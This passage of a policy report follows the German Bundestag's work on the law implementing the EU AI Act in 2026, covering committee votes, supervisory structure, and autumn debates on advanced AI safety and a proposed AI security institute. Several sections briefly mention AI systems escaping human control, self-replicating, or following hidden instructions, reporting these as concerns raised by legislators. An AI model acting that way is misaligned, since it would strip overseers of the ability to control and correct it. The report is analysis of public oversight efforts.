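Some amendments anticipated the "digital omnibus" on AI, a regulation to simplify the AI Act, which the EU was about to adopt. The omnibus moved machinery off the list of products directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements and onto a list of products for which other EU laws set most of the requirements. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the rules on machinery. Without an amendment, the authorities that supervise machines would have lost their right to help from the German coordination centre. The committee preserved that right, along with support from the Federal Institute for Occupational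 Safety and Health. It also extended the German rules on testing high-risk AI under real conditions to AI in regulated products, as the omnibus required.

The Council had approved the omnibus only in principle when the committee voted. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, according to the Rat der Europäischen Union's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026), so the German law did not need immediate correction. The German clause on fines of up to 50,000 euros, for example for companies that withhold documents from an authority, still refers to the AI Act as it stood on 13 June 2024. The AI Act itself sets the much higher fines for serious violations.

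### How the groups voted and why

The committee also voted on two Green proposals: a resolution with 21 demands and an older motion to speed up the implementation of the AI Act. The Bundestag's *2. Ergänzungsmitteilung* (2026) shows that the motion reached the agenda only on 9 June. The Bundestag (2026) recorded the motion's rejection in a separate recommendation.

| Committee vote, 10 June 2026 | For | Against | Abstained |
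|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's amendments | CDU/CSU, SPD, Die Linke | AfD | Greens |
| Bill as amended | CDU/CSU, SPD | AfD, Greens | Die Linke |
| Coalition's resolution | CDU/CSU, SPD | Die Linke | AfD, Greens |
| Greens' 21-point resolution | Greens, Die Linke | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | – |
| Greens' older motion | Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | Die Linke |

The CDU/CSU argued that the law used existing structures rather than creating new bureaucracy, and that supervision and innovation were compatible. The SPD emphasised the improvements made in parliament. It also mentioned difficulties in a trial with authorities and companies, which the new federal-state committee was meant to address. But the coalition's resolution calls for further work towards a "one-stop shop" within the federal system, which implies that the law does not provide one.

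The AfD called the structure bureaucratically bloated, citing 49 million euros in additional annual costs, 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency, and the division of responsibility among six federal and 16 state authorities. The total is correct, but the new posts account for only a small part of it. According to an estimate reported by heise, the federal government will spend 15.9 million euros a year and the states 33.1 million. The states therefore account for two thirds of the cost, for which the AfD said they would receive no compensation. These figures support the party's complaint about divided responsibility better than its complaint about the new posts, which Kilian and the Greens thought too few.

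The Greens objected that the bill came too late, that the last-minute amendments adopted too little of the experts' advice, and that supervision lacked resources, clear responsibilities and independence. Their resolution asked for more staff, a public register of AI in the federal administration, and a ban on biometric identification in public spaces, live or from recordings. The law does not even include the ban on such identification by private parties that three experts had supported in 2024.

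In one of the 21 points, the Greens asked for an analysis of complaints to find patterns, clusters and causes of violations, using nearly the same words that Fetic had suggested for the law. The SPD had invited Fetic, but it voted against the resolution that contained her proposal.

Die Linke abstained mainly over the independence of UKIM. The president of the Federal Network Agency chairs the chamber, and the agency's vice-presidents are its other two members. Die Linke thought this overlap probably violated the AI Act. The Greens wanted an independent office modelled on the one that supervises online platforms under German law, and Fetic also asked for more independence. Kilian was satisfied with the arrangement, which he compared to the agency's existing ruling chambers. He saw an advantage in using the agency's expertise without building a new authority.

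For the systems that UKIM supervises, the AI Act requires a member state to choose either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The German law forbids UKIM to seek or accept instructions, and agency staff answer only to UKIM's members while they work for UKIM. These rules meet the conditions on paper. But UKIM's three members also run an agency within a ministry's area of responsibility, and they depend on the government for that agency's budget and tasks. A ban on instructions cannot remove that dependence, so the objection is serious, although it does not prove that the arrangement is unlawful.

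### From an advisory board to a half-yearly consultation

Ehrig and Vieth-Ditlmann had called for an independent advisory board at the 2024 hearing. The government's bill did not include one. It only gave the coordination centre the task of regularly involving civil society, trade unions, business, research and the states.

At the 2026 hearing, Kilian again raised the idea of a national advisory body, this time with business practitioners as members. Fetic instead proposed that UKIM's annual report to the Bundestag cover the whole application of the AI Act in Germany, and that the lead committee hold regular hearings on it, with extra hearings after serious incidents. She wanted the law to require this.

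The Greens raised the board again in point 11 of their resolution, using the advisory board for the supervision of online platforms as their model. The AI board was to have extensive rights to information, make recommendations on the uniform application of the Act, and have its own office and budget. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected the resolution.

In its resolution, the coalition instead announces that the committee will consult representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research every six months. The SPD presented this as a way to involve civil society and research continuously. The consultations resemble Fetic's hearings more than the Greens' board, but with weaker guarantees. A resolution does not bind the next Bundestag, which may not set up a digital committee. The invited experts have no right to information from the authorities and no staff to prepare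 their work, and the resolution does not require the meetings to be public.

One advantage of the consultation over a board is that the experts speak directly to the members who can amend the law. Its effect will depend on whom the committee invites and whether members use the answers. A board with its own office could have followed a problem between meetings and published its findings even when the majority was not interested.

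The same resolution asks the government to have the Federal Network Agency's advice reviewed regularly, using performance indicators that the agency is to develop. Fetic had suggested such indicators, including processing times and the number of users. The request applies only within the available budget.

### Plenary, Bundesrat and entry into force

The plenary passed the amended bill shortly before 10 p.m. on 11 June, one day after the committee's vote. The official minutes of the Bundestag (2026) record that it adopted both the bill and the resolution as the committee had recommended. It rejected the Greens' older motion and two motions by Die Linke, one on the social risks of AI and the other against automated biometric recognition in public spaces. The minutes do not break down the vote by group, but heise reports that Die Linke voted against the bill after abstaining in the committee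 the day before.

The law did not need the Bundesrat's consent, but the Bundesrat could have called the mediation committee, in which members of both chambers look for a compromise. Hamburg abstained on a proposal to do so, according to the Hamburger Senat (2026). On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call the committee, so the law could go ahead despite the states' earlier objections.

President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed the law on 22 July. The Bundesgesetzblatt published it on 28 July, and it took effect the next day. UKIM must send the Bundestag its first annual report by 31 March 2027, and the government must complete its first evaluation by the end of January 2028.

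## The safety of advanced AI reaches the committee, 2026

In autumn 2026 the Bundestag turned to the dangers of the most capable AI models. The Greens obtained a plenary debate and tabled a motion, the AfD questioned the government in writing, and the government announced that it was building its own capacity to assess such models. The digital committee's role is less clear, and it is not known to have held its own hearing on the safety of advanced AI in 2026.

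### What AI safety means in these debates

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so *KI-Sicherheit* covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. One worry is that somebody will misuse a capable model to break into computer networks or develop weapons. The AfD asked about the risk to computer networks in October 2026. According to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), the question followed reports that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could quickly find weaknesses in existing software. That ability is as useful to attackers as it is to companies repairing their own programs.

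Members also worry about losing control of systems that act on their own. The AfD had asked about this more than a year earlier, in a question whose first signatory was Robin Jünger, later its rapporteur on the implementing law. The Bundesregierung's answer of 22 July 2025, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen*, reprints the party's argument that such risks were no longer only theoretical, because they were already appearing in experiments. The question also covered the oversight of AI safety research.

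The government cannot judge either danger well unless somebody tests the models for it. The industry association Bitkom argues in its 2026 position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* that the government does not know in enough detail what the most advanced models can do, and that Germany is therefore poorly prepared.

Even perfect enforcement of the implementing law would leave most of the dangers discussed in the autumn unaddressed. German authorities supervise AI systems according to their use, but a model's ability to find security holes does not depend on any declared use, and the European Commission is responsible for the models themselves.

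The Greens pursued both subjects in separate motions. In a motion that the Bundestag printed in July 2026, they called for quick and practical implementation of the AI Act, strong independent supervisors and effective rules against discrimination. They wanted people and companies to be able to rely on AI being used safely, transparently, fairly and traceably. Safety here meant the safety of AI products in use, while the motion they brought to the plenary in November concerned the risks of powerful systems themselves.

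### The committee's sessions and the Research Committee's discussion

The Bundestag's *30. Sitzung (teilweise öffentlich)* (2026) announced a partly public session of the digital committee for 24 June, two weeks after the committee finished its work on the implementing law. The Bundestag's *39. Sitzung (teilweise öffentlich)* (2026) schedules the 39th session, also partly public, for 9 December. Members may well have discussed AI safety between these dates without holding a hearing on it.

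Another committee, the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment, scheduled the only expert discussion known to be about AI safety for 9 October. Its title was "Safety of AI in the age of AI agents" (Bundestag, *Fachgespräch*, 2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, for instance by writing and running programs. They make loss of control a more practical concern because they can do damage before anyone has read their output.

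There is no sign that the digital committee was a co-host. The subject fits the Research Committee's remit, which includes assessing the consequences of new technology. The drawback is that experts who speak there inform a different group of members from those who prepared the implementing law. The digital committee itself had at least heard warnings about self-replicating systems and hidden instructions in its 2023 hearing on generative AI.

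### The September debate

On 25 September 2026 the plenary held an *Aktuelle Stunde* on AI regulation, a debate on a topical subject with short speeches and no vote. The Greens had put it on the agenda, and speakers from several other groups thanked them for it, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The newspaper summed up the debate as a question of whether developers in Germany have enough freedom and what has become of the state's promise to protect people.

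Members of several groups spoke in favour of more safety and more German independence in AI, according to the dpa-AFX news agency report *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). These aims are partly compatible, because a country that depends on foreign developers also depends on them for information about what their models can do. But a government that wants its own companies to catch up has a reason to spare them strict requirements, a conflict that had already arisen over foundation models in 2023. Since an *Aktuelle Stunde* ends without a vote, members did not have to choose between the two aims, and the friendly reception is little evidence of whether the other groups would support a particular measure.

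### The government's answer and the Greens' motion

A month later, the Bundestag news item *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (27 October 2026) reported that the government saw a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI. The government was expanding its ability to analyse and assess advanced models independently, and it supported common safety standards.

Two days later, the Bundestag's news service reported in *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026) that the Greens were asking for stricter safety rules for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI systems. They wanted the government to strengthen the state's control structures and press for binding safety requirements.

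The main difference is the word "binding". A common standard can be voluntary, and a developer who ignores it may face no penalty. The Greens' demand for stronger control structures also implies that the state could intervene, whereas an independent assessment only gives the government information about what a model can do. A law can require developers to test their models and report the results while the tests are still improving. The government might reply that nobody can write sensible requirements before the research is done, which is a fair point about technical details, such as which test a model must pass, but a weaker reason to put off all obligations.

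Germany could not introduce such requirements for models on its own, because the AI Act does not let member states restrict the sale of AI. The Greens therefore had good reason to ask the government to press for binding rules, which it would have to do mainly in Brussels and in international negotiations.

Motion 21/8810 is titled, in translation, "Strengthen AI safety – effectively limit the risks of powerful AI systems". *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026), a preview on the Bundestag's website, announced the motion's first debate for 13 November. The plenary had set aside 30 minutes, after which the motion was to go to committee. The digital committee is the likely lead committee, since the Bundestag files news about the Greens' demands and the committee's own sessions under the same keyword, state modernisation.

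The motion is unlikely to pass, since the governing groups rejected both of the Greens' proposals in June. Even a successful motion would only ask the government to act, without legal force. But the lead committee has to deal with any motion that the plenary refers to it, and the Greens could then request a hearing.

### The planned AI security institute

In the Seoul Declaration, adopted at an international AI summit in South Korea in 2024, Germany promised to support creating or expanding institutes that study the safety of advanced AI. Bitkom reports that the government now plans to keep this promise but has left important design questions open. The capacity the government described in October could become a new institute or grow within existing authorities such as the BSI, the federal office for information security.

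Bitkom wants a separate institute modelled on the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023. It would test current and forthcoming models under controlled conditions, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. It would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would also develop technical safeguards, work with its foreign counterparts and the EU's AI Office, and report regularly to the ministries and the National Security Council. Other bodies would remain responsible for labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics.

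The association firmly opposes giving the institute any regulatory power. The British institute it is modelled on relies on developers voluntarily providing access to unreleased models, which they do because they benefit from its expertise. A body that could also punish them would probably get less access. Nicole Büttner-Thiel reasoned similarly in 2024, when she wanted the authority's sandbox advisers kept separate from its inspectors. Bitkom also has an interest, since its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, and an institute would test some of them.

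A developer can withdraw voluntary access, perhaps just when a model is most worrying. An institute without powers could warn of a dangerous model but not delay its release. In 2023, Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke had asked whether authorities should examine models before release. Bitkom's institute would do part of that work, but only with the developer's consent. Cooperation with the AI Office could make up for some of these weaknesses, because the Commission has powers over developers that a German institute would lack.

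The proposal is expensive by the standards of German AI supervision.

| | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom's proposed institute | At least €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year | No number given |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than €76 million a year | More than 250 |
| Supervision under the implementing law | About €49 million a year, federal and state governments together | 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency |

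Bitkom wants the money released in stages, and only as the institute hires leading researchers. The condition is sensible, because a well-funded institute with mediocre staff could reassure the government without being able to find the dangers. Bitkom wants the search to begin with a technical director with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. The British institute attracted leading researchers within eleven weeks, with competitive salaries and the prime minister's personal help.

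This is harder to copy in Germany, where budget rules generally forbid organisations that depend on federal grants from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom therefore proposes setting up the institute as a limited company owned by the federal government, which the cabinet could found quickly by its own decision. It also proposes a law that would exempt the institute from the pay rule and later give it access to classified information.

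This arrangement would give the digital committee a say, though a late one. Bitkom wants to attach the institute to the digital ministry, so the committee would be the natural lead for the bill, while the budget committee would decide on most of the money. By the time the digital committee received the bill, the cabinet could already have settled the institute's tasks and appointed its director. It is not yet clear what the rapporteurs want from an institute, but the Greens' call for binding requirements and stronger state control suggests that they would not be satisfied with a body that only does research.
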